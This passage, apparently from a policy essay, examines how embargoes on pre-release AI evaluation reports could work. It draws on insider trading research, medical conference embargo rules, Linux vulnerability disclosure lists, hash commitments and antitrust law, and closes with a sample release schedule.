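US law forbids much of this. *Insider Trading in the Clinical Trial Setting* (Horwich and Brawley, 2023) explains that trading on important non-public information can be fraud against whoever supplied it in confidence. Under a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, a person who agrees to keep information confidential owes a duty of trust. In one case, a doctor who led a trial at one site had promised "strict confidence". After receiving bad news, he sold his shares in the sponsor, then bought options that would gain value if the share price fell.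 A court sentenced him to six months in prison.

That doctor had signed agreements and left a record of his trades. The ASCO members had only received a book with a notice in it, which isn't obviously an agreement. Similarly, a reporter who receives an unsolicited press release hasn't accepted its embargo. The rule also covers people who have a history of sharing confidences with the source and should know that it expects secrecy, which might include long-standing members. Prosecutors must also prove that a defendant acted knowingly or recklessly, not just carelessly.

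### Trading before the Federal Reserve speaks

Economic news offers a better test than medical conferences because release times are exact and exchanges record trades to the second. *Can information be locked up?* (Bernile, Hu and Tang, 2016) examines major US announcements from September 1997 to June 2013. It looks for trading on embargoed information in the half hour before each release, when accredited reporters already had it.

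Their method has three steps. First, they identified the announcements that surprised investors, since there is little profit in knowing early what everyone expects. For the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, they worked out the expected rate from futures prices. They counted a decision as a surprise if it differed from that expectation by at least 0.125 percentage points, as 25 of the 126 decisions did.

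Next they measured whether more trades came from eager buyers or eager sellers of futures on the S&P 500 share index. If B is the volume that buyers initiated and S the volume that sellers initiated, the order imbalance is

(B − S) / (B + S)

Finally, they compared the imbalance before surprises with the imbalance before other decisions and on ordinary days. They reversed the sign for bad news, so a positive number always meant trading in the direction that turned out to be profitable.

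Before surprises, the imbalance was 8.4 to 9.4 percentage points higher than before other decisions. If 1,000 equal trades would normally split evenly, an imbalance of 9% means that 545 were on the right side and 455 on the wrong side. There was no such pattern in the half hour before the embargo began, so the well-timed trading started at about the time reporters received the news.

Estimated total profits across all the surprises and markets studied range from $4.5 million, or about $180,000 per surprise, to $210.5 million. The range is wide because nobody knows which trades were informed. The low figure includes only the excess orders, while the high figure includes every transaction in the window, as if an informed trader were behind each one. The high figure is an unrealistic upper bound, since most people trading index futures on a given afternoon have other reasons.

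The result depends on the definition of a surprise. Under a different standard method, only four decisions qualified, and the imbalance before them was not statistically significant. In the main test, the imbalance was concentrated before unexpectedly good news, and only six of the 25 surprises were bad news. Tests with several other definitions usually found the same pattern, so it is probably real, but the evidence comes from a small number of afternoons.

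Bernile and colleagues found no sign of informed trading for the monthly employment figures, gross domestic product (GDP) or inflation. A 2015 draft used consumer prices as the inflation measure, while the published version names producer prices. They link the suspicious trading to the timing of the Federal Reserve's embargoes, but they don't compare the agencies' security rules, so their results don't show that the Labor Department guarded its lockup better than the Federal Reserve. They also couldn't find an official document on how long the Federal Reserve's lockups lasted.

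Another reason for caution, according to the study, is that the other figures came out at 8:30 a.m., before the US stock market opened, when far fewer people were trading index futures. Someone with a leaked employment figure would have found it harder to place a large bet without attracting attention, and might have used the currency market, which the study didn't cover. Finding no suspicious trades in one market therefore doesn't prove that nothing leaked.

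### Leaks or good forecasts?

A trader can also correctly anticipate an announcement without seeing secret information. *Price Drift before U.S. Macroeconomic News* (Kurov, Sancetta and colleagues, 2017) examined this explanation for early price moves, using 30 US economic announcements between January 2008 and March 2014. Twenty of these moved share or bond prices. Before nine of the twenty, prices began to move in the right direction about 30 minutes ahead of the release, and this early drift made up about 40% of the total change on average.

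Two of the nine were GDP releases. Bernile and colleagues had found nothing for GDP, but they had tested it only in share index futures, and the drift appeared in government bond futures. Someone looking for silent use has to guess which market the culprit traded in.

Kurov and colleagues then asked the organisations by phone and email how they released their figures. Some posted them on a website for everyone at once, some used lockup rooms, and three sent them electronically to reporters who had to promise to wait. Two of those three showed drift, and in a statistical comparison across announcements, drift was stronger where a promise was the only protection. This supports the idea that reporters or their colleagues leaked. But two manufacturing and services indexes drifted even though no reporter received them early, so press leaks can't explain all of the drift.

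Better forecasting could explain some of the rest. Traders may buy private data, such as surveys or automatically collected online prices, to predict an official figure. The researchers obtained three such datasets, and one, which tracked online prices, helped predict surprises in consumer price inflation. But inflation announcements showed no drift, so this example shows that useful private data exists but doesn't explain the suspicious cases. The researchers also tried to improve on the published consensus by using only the best-ranked forecasters. This worked for five of the 20 announcements, only one of which had shown drift. Good forecasting from public information therefore looks like a poor explanation. Forecasting from private data is hard to rule out because firms that own such data rarely reveal it.

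A change in British policy allowed a cleaner test. Until July 2017, when the UK's statistics office ended the practice, ministers and officials received some UK economic figures a day early. By one press count, more than 100 people had access, and the number who saw GDP early had grown from about ten in 2006 to around 50. Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe (2022), in *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading*, found that before the change, the pound's exchange rate drifted strongly ahead of three announcements. Afterward, the drift weakened and the market reacted more strongly at the official release time.

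This is the best evidence that early readers caused the drift, because the list of readers changed while the announcements stayed the same. Forecasters presumably kept their skills, so forecasting is unlikely to explain the change. Reporters also kept their early access in secure rooms, which suggests that the source was the officials who lost theirs. However, the study can't be used to identify anyone who leaked or traded.

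### What a rival developer could do

A rival can use early results about an AI model in ways that are even harder to trace than a trade. It could move its launch date or change which comparisons it publishes. For example, a company that learns a competitor's unreleased model does badly at long software tasks can build its own announcement around those tasks and truthfully say it chose them because customers care about them.

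The most valuable use of early information may be to redirect research. Suppose a company is considering five equally promising methods, only one of which works, and each takes a month to try. On average it will need three months to find the right one. If it hears which method worked elsewhere, it needs one month. It still has to run the experiment itself, so its records will contain a real result. An outside reviewer could unintentionally give this kind of hint by sounding unsurprised when someone at another company mentions an idea.

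A suspicious move by a rival is also weak evidence that it saw the results early. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival has seen them, and that it would change its launch date 60% of the time if it had, and 20% of the time for other reasons if it hadn't. If the date does change, the chance that the rival had seen the results rises only to 25% (0.06 / (0.06 + 0.18)), so an accusation would be wrong three times out of four.

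Economists could detect a pattern in trading before Federal Reserve decisions because they had 126 decisions and a complete record of trades. It would be harder to detect a rival using early evaluation results to change its research plans, because a developer makes only a handful of major releases a year and there is no comparable record of why a research manager drops one project and starts another. Securities law doesn't help either, because changing a research plan isn't trading in securities.

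Reviewers could also trade on AI results. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is publicly traded, as are Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba. News about OpenAI can also matter to Microsoft, which owns part of it, and news about Anthropic can matter to Amazon and Google, which have invested in it. A reviewer who traded on information covered by an NDA with one of these developers would be taking a serious legal risk. The temptation is probably modest in most cases, though, because a single evaluation is only a small factor in the value of a company as large as Alphabet, much as one trial matters less to a large drug company than to a small one.

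Prediction markets, where people bet on specific events, remove that obstacle because insiders can bet on the exact fact they promised to keep secret. A contract might pay $1 if a company releases a certain model by the end of the month. If it costs 30 cents, an employee or reviewer who knows that the launch is on Thursday can more than triple their money without guessing how investors will react. Here too, a winning bet could plausibly have an honest explanation, because outsiders also predict launch dates from job advertisements, website code and executives' hints. And if many insiders bet, everyone else, including rival developers, will be able to infer the launch from the price.

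### The Navier–Stokes dispute

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours.

The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the subject with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen the work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool during the preceding two months, and the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

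The two accounts differ, but they don't contradict each other on every point. A team can hear that a method is promising without seeing any of the work, and a one-sentence remark may be enough to decide where to send 10,000 agents. OpenAI's researchers or agents may equally have chosen the method themselves. Good mathematicians often reach similar ideas at the same time, and rival AI companies have made the same discoveries separately in other fields.

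A computer can check that every step of the proof is correct, but not where the idea came from. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, which needs no outside force. This shows that they had serious work in progress, but not that OpenAI knew about it. The most useful evidence would be OpenAI's internal messages and the first instructions to its agents. The company controls those records, and even a complete set might not include an informal conversation.

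It is harder to tell whether someone used early information when the work is fast. When a proof took years, colleagues could usually trace how the idea developed through drafts, talks and letters. If a proof takes 88 hours, someone could hear a hint on Monday and have a result by the weekend, leaving very few intermediate steps to examine.

The argument over the prompts concerns a way for information to reach a competitor that embargoes were never designed to prevent. A journalist who writes about a paper doesn't normally send notes to a competing journal, but a researcher who uses an AI company's tool sends that company pieces of unfinished work. Similarly, an outside reviewer who used one developer's coding agent to build tests for another developer's unreleased model could put confidential details on a rival's servers while keeping every promise not to publish or talk about the model.

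## What can be added where reputation is not enough?

Reputation fails in different ways for different people. A developer that breaks a promise can still sell its model, a reviewer may need the developer's permission to publish, and a host will rarely catch someone who uses early information without publishing it. No single rule solves all of these problems, but medical societies and software companies have tried many of the measures that could be added, on people with money at stake.

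### A publication date the developer can't move

A contract could give the reviewer a right to publish on a fixed date, whatever the findings are, even if the developer hasn't replied by then. Under terms like OpenAI's, which require approval but set no deadline for it, a developer can block a report by not answering.

The developer could still ask for cuts, but only of material on a short list that both sides had agreed on beforehand, such as training methods, security details and instructions that would help someone cause harm. If they disagreed about a cut, a third person named in the contract would decide within a few days. The report would include a note on how much was cut and whether the cuts affected the conclusions.

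This gives the developer less control over its trade secrets, since the third person might judge wrongly. The developer could also still choose a different reviewer next time. A contract covering its next three major models would weaken that threat, because the reviewer would keep the other two even after a harsh report on the first.

### The cardiology rules

The American College of Cardiology's rules for its March 2026 meeting are probably the fullest written precedent for an embargo involving commercial parties. The college hosts the embargo, but the results belong to researchers and to the companies that pay for trials. It gives each group separate duties.

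| Group | Main duties before the embargo ends | Possible penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | Use the material only to prepare coverage, and share it only with people working on the story | Expulsion, no press credentials this year or next, no embargoed papers from the college's journals |
| Companies | Hold no promotional media events that reveal results, give no embargoed interviews without permission, and submit press releases a week ahead | Loss of access to the exhibitors' newsroom, removal from the meeting |
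| Investigators (the researchers who run a trial) | Don't discuss results with the press or at industry events, and tell co-authors when the embargo ends | Removal of the study from the programme |

Investigators may still discuss a trial among themselves in closed meetings that the college has approved. An AI embargo needs a similar exception so that reviewers can consult one another.

The college also refuses press credentials and embargoed material to financial analysts, industry representatives, publicists and anyone who writes for a publication with a single sponsor. This takes little effort and excludes the readers with the most obvious reason to trade, but it can't stop an eligible reporter from calling an analyst. A strict version would also be hard to apply in AI, where many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or own shares in one. A host could exclude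 rivals' current staff and investors and ask everyone else to declare their interests.

A publicly traded company may have to tell investors about an important result before the embargo ends. The college allows this if the company's lawyer signs a letter stating that securities law requires the disclosure and that the company is revealing no more than necessary. The college wants the letter and any press release at least a week in advance. ASCO, the oncology society, has a similar exception and prefers a company to say that a trial met its main goal, not that survival rose by 20%. The same exception would suit Alphabet or Meta if a bad evaluation delayed an important product. Putting their name to the letter gives the lawyer a professional reason not to exaggerate the company's legal duty, though the lawyer may still be wrong.

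If a company skips these steps, the college can drop the study from its press releases, move it out of the prominent "late-breaking" sessions or remove it from the programme entirely. In 2013 the college cancelled the PREVAIL talk after Boston Scientific's early email. Milder penalties are easier to impose, so companies have more reason to expect them. But the rules mostly list what the college *may* do, without matching penalties to offences, so it could still treat a large sponsor more gently than a small one.

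These penalties depend on the college controlling something companies want, a place on the programme. An AI host would have to create an equivalent. For instance, reviewers could agree to release their reports only through the host, or large customers could ask for a report from the host before they buy.

### An independent host and a ban on use

An independent host would prevent a developer from setting the date for news about itself, but a host that depended on fees from four developers would hesitate to punish any of them. The informatics olympiad had a similar conflict of interest, because it took substantial payments from the AI companies whose announcements it was trying to control. Equal fees, paid in advance, would help. A host would also attract hackers, as EurekAlert! did in 2016, so it should store only the dates and the names of those with early access, not copies of the reports.

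A trading ban deals with one kind of silent use. From a study's submission until its release, ASCO forbids authors, sponsors, journalists and others to trade on the results or give them to anyone who might. The first author must accept this on behalf of everyone involved in the study, which is a clearer agreement than the notice ASCO once printed in its book of abstracts. However, the penalty is that ASCO may reject the study, which punishes the authors but not a trader who heard the results from one of them.

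A trading ban for AI reviewers would need to extend to prediction markets and product decisions. The simplest wording would forbid using the information for anything but the review. Like a ban on trading alone, this would be easy to write but hard to enforce without some record of who read what.

### Lockups and logs

Secure access can provide that record. Hurel and colleagues list controls such as systems that block data exports, logs of each session, and passwords that expire automatically. Charnock and colleagues add rooms where reviewers read documents on site, as auditors in other industries do. These measures closely resemble government lockups.

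In the earlier example of silent use, a host noticed one case in five and traced one in ten of those, so the chance of punishment was 2%. If logs allowed it to trace half of the cases it noticed, the chance would rise to 10% (0.2 × 0.5). A permanent ban would then deter anyone who stood to gain less than about ten weeks' worth of access, up from two. However, logs can't record what a reviewer remembers and repeats in conversation.

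Secure systems also slow the work. Charnock and colleagues note that secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer, still require all parties to be online at the same time. If the developer keeps the logs, it can also see which tests the reviewer has tried and prepare its reply before the report exists. Hurel and colleagues partly address this by making session logging a joint responsibility.

A list of permitted software would be easy to add. It could bar reviewers from using one developer's coding agent on another developer's secrets.

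### Embargoes on software flaws

Software and hardware companies have long kept embargoes with their commercial rivals, because one flaw often affects all of them. The best-known case is Meltdown and Spectre, a group of flaws in Intel, AMD and ARM processors that could let a malicious program read passwords and other secrets from a computer's memory.

The companies had agreed to disclose the flaws on January 9, 2018. Dozens of organisations kept the secret for almost six months, according to TechTarget's *Huge coordinated vulnerability disclosure needed for Meltdown*, before the press and security researchers began to guess what it was. Google disclosed the flaws early, on January 3, because reports and speculation had raised the risk of attacks, according to its *Today's CPU vulnerability* (2018). All About Circuits reports that many engineers were still testing their repairs because they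 thought they had until January 9.

Six months is far longer than the AI companies managed at the 2025 mathematical olympiad, most likely because a company that revealed the software flaws early would have exposed its own customers to attack. Announcing a good test score early does not harm a developer's customers. Experience with software flaws is therefore a better guide to embargoes on dangerous findings, such as a trick that defeats several companies' safeguards, than to embargoes on scores that a developer wants to advertise.

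**A limit of two weeks.** Companies and volunteer projects that distribute Linux, a free operating system, share news of unpublished flaws on private mailing lists. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets out the conditions:

- An embargo may last at most 14 days, and the hosts prefer less than seven.
- Members may use the information only to fix the flaw for their users, apart from rare emergency repairs to their own systems.
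- A member who leaks must immediately tell the list and the person who reported the flaw, then investigate and report how far the leak went.
- When the embargo ends, the person who reported the flaw must publish enough detail for outsiders to fix it too. They may hold back working attack code for longer.

The last condition makes publication a duty, which is the opposite of a veto. It also suggests handling a dangerous finding about an AI model by publishing the finding on time and the method later or not at all.

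Members mostly respect the limit. Openwall (2026) counted 139 reports between January and October 2026, with a median embargo of 6.7 days. The longest embargo exceeded 14 days in nine of those ten months, but in four of them by less than a day. Some of the longest recorded embargoes are misleading. One flaw is listed at 26 days because nobody posted it to the designated public list until then, although it had appeared elsewhere after six. The longest, at nearly 58 days, was for a report labelled "AI slop" when it was eventually posted publicly.

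A time limit can also push people to bypass the host. In a 2023 discussion on the oss-sec mailing list, one participant complained that people were solving complex problems privately and telling the distributors only at the end. Another thought this was fine, since not all distributors need to take part in the early analysis. An AI developer facing a short limit might likewise prepare its answer to every likely criticism before giving a reviewer the model.

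The parties also have to agree on when the clock starts. According to a document on Patchew, the Linux kernel security team counts from when a fix is available, while the distributors' list counts from the first message, and this difference makes coordination harder. AI evaluations have the same problem. METR's time with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would look much shorter if counted from when METR had a final model without a suspected bug.

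An embargo can end early when someone outside it finds the same flaw. On May 7, 2026, the distributors learned of Dirty Frag, a serious Linux flaw that Hyunwoo Kim had discovered. It was meant to stay secret for five days, but the embargo lasted about four hours. iTNews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* reports that another developer had spotted the problem in a public code change and, unaware of the embargo, published it. "Anyone can read code commits," the developer said. Kim then released the details before all the fixes were ready.

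Jericho (2026), in *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead*, argues that a fully coordinated release is impossible because so many companies depend on Linux. The figures above suggest this goes too far, because most embargoes on the list last for days without an obvious accident. But AI is making such accidents more likely. Clemens Lang reported in April, on a list that Openwall (2026) hosts, that independent groups using language models were finding the same flaws during the embargo period. Another contributor thought people should treat any flaw that a language model finds as already public.

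Much the same applies to evaluations of a model already on sale, since anyone can run the same test. Long secrecy makes more sense before release, when few people have access to the model.

The extreme solution is to give nobody early access. EurekAlert! offers scheduled posting, which shows a press release to reporters and the public at the same time, and doesn't consider this an embargo. ASCO moved towards this solution when it began releasing most abstracts to everyone at once. If a reviewer did this, nobody could trade on the report or attack it in advance, but the developer couldn't correct a mistake or remove a dangerous detail before publication. Showing the report to the developer alone a few days early is a reasonable compromise.

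### Proving a date without revealing the result

Rivals often rush because they fear losing credit for a result. A hash commitment lets them prove later that they had it by a certain date, without revealing it at the time.

A hash function is a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, which works like a fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good function, nobody can feasibly work backwards from the fingerprint to the file, or find a second file that matches it. A reviewer would use one as follows:

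1. The reviewer finishes the report, R, and generates a long random number, s.
2. The reviewer joins them together and calculates the fingerprint h = H(s, R), where H is the hash function.
3. The reviewer publishes h somewhere that records the date and that the reviewer can't alter.
4. On release day, the reviewer publishes R and s.
5. Anyone can repeat the calculation. If the answer is h, the report existed on the recorded date and nobody has changed it since.

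The random number prevents guessing. Suppose a company commits to the sentence "Our model scored 35 out of 42". A rival that guessed the wording could calculate fingerprints for all 43 possible scores and see which one matched. If the company adds a random number 256 binary digits long, the rival would also have to guess that number, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

Anthropic already does something similar for software flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) could not describe most of the flaws the model had found, because attackers might have used them before anyone fixed them. Instead, they published fingerprints of some of the reports and promised to reveal each of those reports within 135 days of telling the software's owner about the flaw.

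Anthropic's (2026) public ledger held 7,349 fingerprints by November 2, 2026. The company adds the severity of each flaw after sending the report, and the name of the software when the disclosure period ends. But the ledger's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date when the company calculated or first listed the fingerprint, so a sceptic can rely only on the date when the fingerprint became public. An independent host that recorded each fingerprint as it arrived would solve this problem.

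In the earlier example of a race between two developers, a developer gained 5 by being first, lost 15 by being beaten and lost 9 by being excluded. Waiting was the better choice only if the chance that the rival would publish early was below 40%. Suppose half of what is at stake is credit for getting the result first, and commitments protect that half completely. Being first then gains a developer 2.5, and being beaten loses it 7.5. That is less than the 9 it would lose by being excluded, so each developer should wait even if the other is certain to publish early.

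The true share may be much smaller. In July 2025, Google DeepMind could have published a fingerprint of its olympiad proofs on the day of OpenAI's announcement, but OpenAI would still have gotten the headlines. Customers and investors may care more about headlines than about who can prove an earlier date. In the Navier–Stokes dispute, fingerprints of early drafts could have shown what Buckmaster and Alpöge had written before September 8, but not whether anyone at OpenAI had heard about it.

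**Finding missing reports.** Commitments may be more useful against a veto. In the earlier example of 100 reviews, developers blocked ten unfavourable ones. If reviewers had published a fingerprint of every report, readers would know that ten were missing and could ask about them, though they still wouldn't know what those reports contained.

A fingerprint doesn't show that a report is true. A company could also commit to five contradictory predictions and reveal only the one that came true. To prevent this, a host can number the commitments and require an explanation for any that aren't revealed. Anthropic's ledger keeps withdrawn entries visible and marks them, which is a partial safeguard. A reviewer with a strict NDA may need permission to publish even a fingerprint, because it reveals that a review took place.

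### May rivals agree on a date?

Competition law limits how far developers can coordinate. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", whatever the reasons for them. Felstead explains that these include agreements to limit output, and that a pact among developers about when to release products could count as one.

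A promise to hold back test results could also delay the release of models, because developers usually publish results at launch. If two developers agree to say nothing about their new models until June 1, they may in practice have agreed not to launch before then, even though the promise would still allow them to sell the models.

Safety might not be an accepted excuse. In a case Felstead cites, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act.

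Separate contracts are safer than a direct pact between developers. Felstead considers a scheme for pausing AI development in which each developer signs only with a shared auditor, and finds it more defensible than a direct pact. The scheme is still risky because one company's failed test would restrict another company's output. An embargo can avoid that problem if each report's date depends only on that developer's own launch and the reviewer never tells one developer another's dates. However, separate contracts don't make rivals publish at the same hour, so they don't stop a race.

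The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. In February 2026 they asked for comments on possible new guidelines but had not yet published a draft. Information sharing is one of the subjects on which the FTC wants advice. An article in Lawfare suggests that Congress could explicitly protect safety work, as it already protects companies that share information about cyberattacks.

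Uncertainty about antitrust law may already have limited which models companies test together. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an argument that antitrust concerns could discourage joint tests of unreleased models, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025. But the companies had other reasons to keep unreleased models from a rival, so the law may have made little difference.

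### A schedule for one release

The schedule below is an invented example that combines several of these additions. One developer has signed a contract with one reviewer, and an independent host keeps the dates. The test window is 20 business days, the figure in the European Union's Code of Practice, and the count ignores public holidays.

| Date in 2027 | Working day | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, March 22 | – | Deadline for signing the contract and for everyone with early access to declare their interests |
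| Monday, April 5 | 1 | The reviewer confirms that access to the near-final model works, which starts the clock |
| Friday, April 30 | 20 | Testing ends |
| Friday, May 7 | 25 | The reviewer sends the draft report to the developer, and the host publishes its fingerprint |
| Wednesday, May 12 | 28 | Deadline for the developer's factual corrections and requests for cuts |
| Friday, May 14 | 30 | The reviewer decides on corrections, and the host decides on any disputed cuts |
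| Monday, May 17 | 31 | Reporters who have accepted an embargo receive the final report |
| Tuesday, May 18 | 32 | The developer launches the model, and the reviewer publishes at the same time |
| Tuesday, June 15 | – | Last possible date for publishing the report, even without a launch |

The reviewer could later use the draft's fingerprint to prove what the report contained before the developer saw it, for example to a court or a parliamentary committee. If a cut is disputed, the host would read the relevant passages on the reviewer's system and keep no copy.

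If the developer replaces the model with a substantially different one on April 14, the 20 days start again on April 15. Every later step moves by eight working days, and the planned launch moves to May 28. This gives the developer a reason to hand over a nearly finished version.

The main objection is that six weeks is a long time when major releases can be only two months apart. A developer can run its own final tests during those six weeks. Even so, it might accept the full schedule only for models much more capable than their predecessors, and want a shorter one for minor updates.

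Suppose that someone posts a leaked chart from the draft on May 13. Whoever notices tells the host immediately. The Linux distributors' embargo ends early only after "substantially complete publication by others", and the host could apply the same test. One chart wouldn't meet that test, so the embargo would continue, but the host would confirm publicly that a review exists and will appear by June 15.

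If the whole draft leaks, the host lifts the embargo for everyone within two hours, and the reviewer publishes the current version marked as preliminary. The reviewer may also publish immediately if the developer releases its own scores or criticises the findings before the embargo ends, which removes most of the advantage of speaking first.

Penalties would follow a fixed scale. A reviewer who breaks the embargo by accident and quickly admits it gets a warning the first time and loses early access for six months the second time. A reviewer who deliberately leaks the results or trades on them loses all future access and pays damages. The host can't take away a developer's access to its own model, but if the developer breaks the embargo, the host can print a notice of the break at the top of the developer's next three reports.

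If the developer postpones the launch to June 1, the report appears that day. If it postpones to July, the report still appears on June 15. If the developer abandons the model, the report appears on June 15 without the model's name or any details that would help a rival. Developers will dislike this, particularly if they dropped the model because of what the reviewer found, and the report should credit them for dropping it. Without the rule, though, a developer could keep any finding secret by never releasing the model.

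Suppose that on April 20 the reviewer finds that the model can guide a beginner through a serious biological attack. Hurel and colleagues recommend contracts that require a reviewer to tell the developer about such abilities within a set number of hours. In this schedule the limit is 24 hours, and the reviewer may tell a named government body at the same time without asking permission. The contract has to state this right because California's whistleblower law doesn't protect outside reviewers.

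If only the developer and the reviewer have the model, a public warning can probably wait. If customers are already using it, or someone has stolen a copy, the reviewer publishes a short warning at once and leaves out the method.

ASCO's exceptions show why this right should be automatic. A company that needs to inform investors only has to send ASCO a lawyer's letter in the proper form, but someone who wants to release results early to protect public health has to ask for permission, which ASCO grants only in extremely rare circumstances. A reviewer who finds an urgent danger should be able to warn people first and justify the decision to the host afterwards, with penalties if the warning had no reasonable basis.
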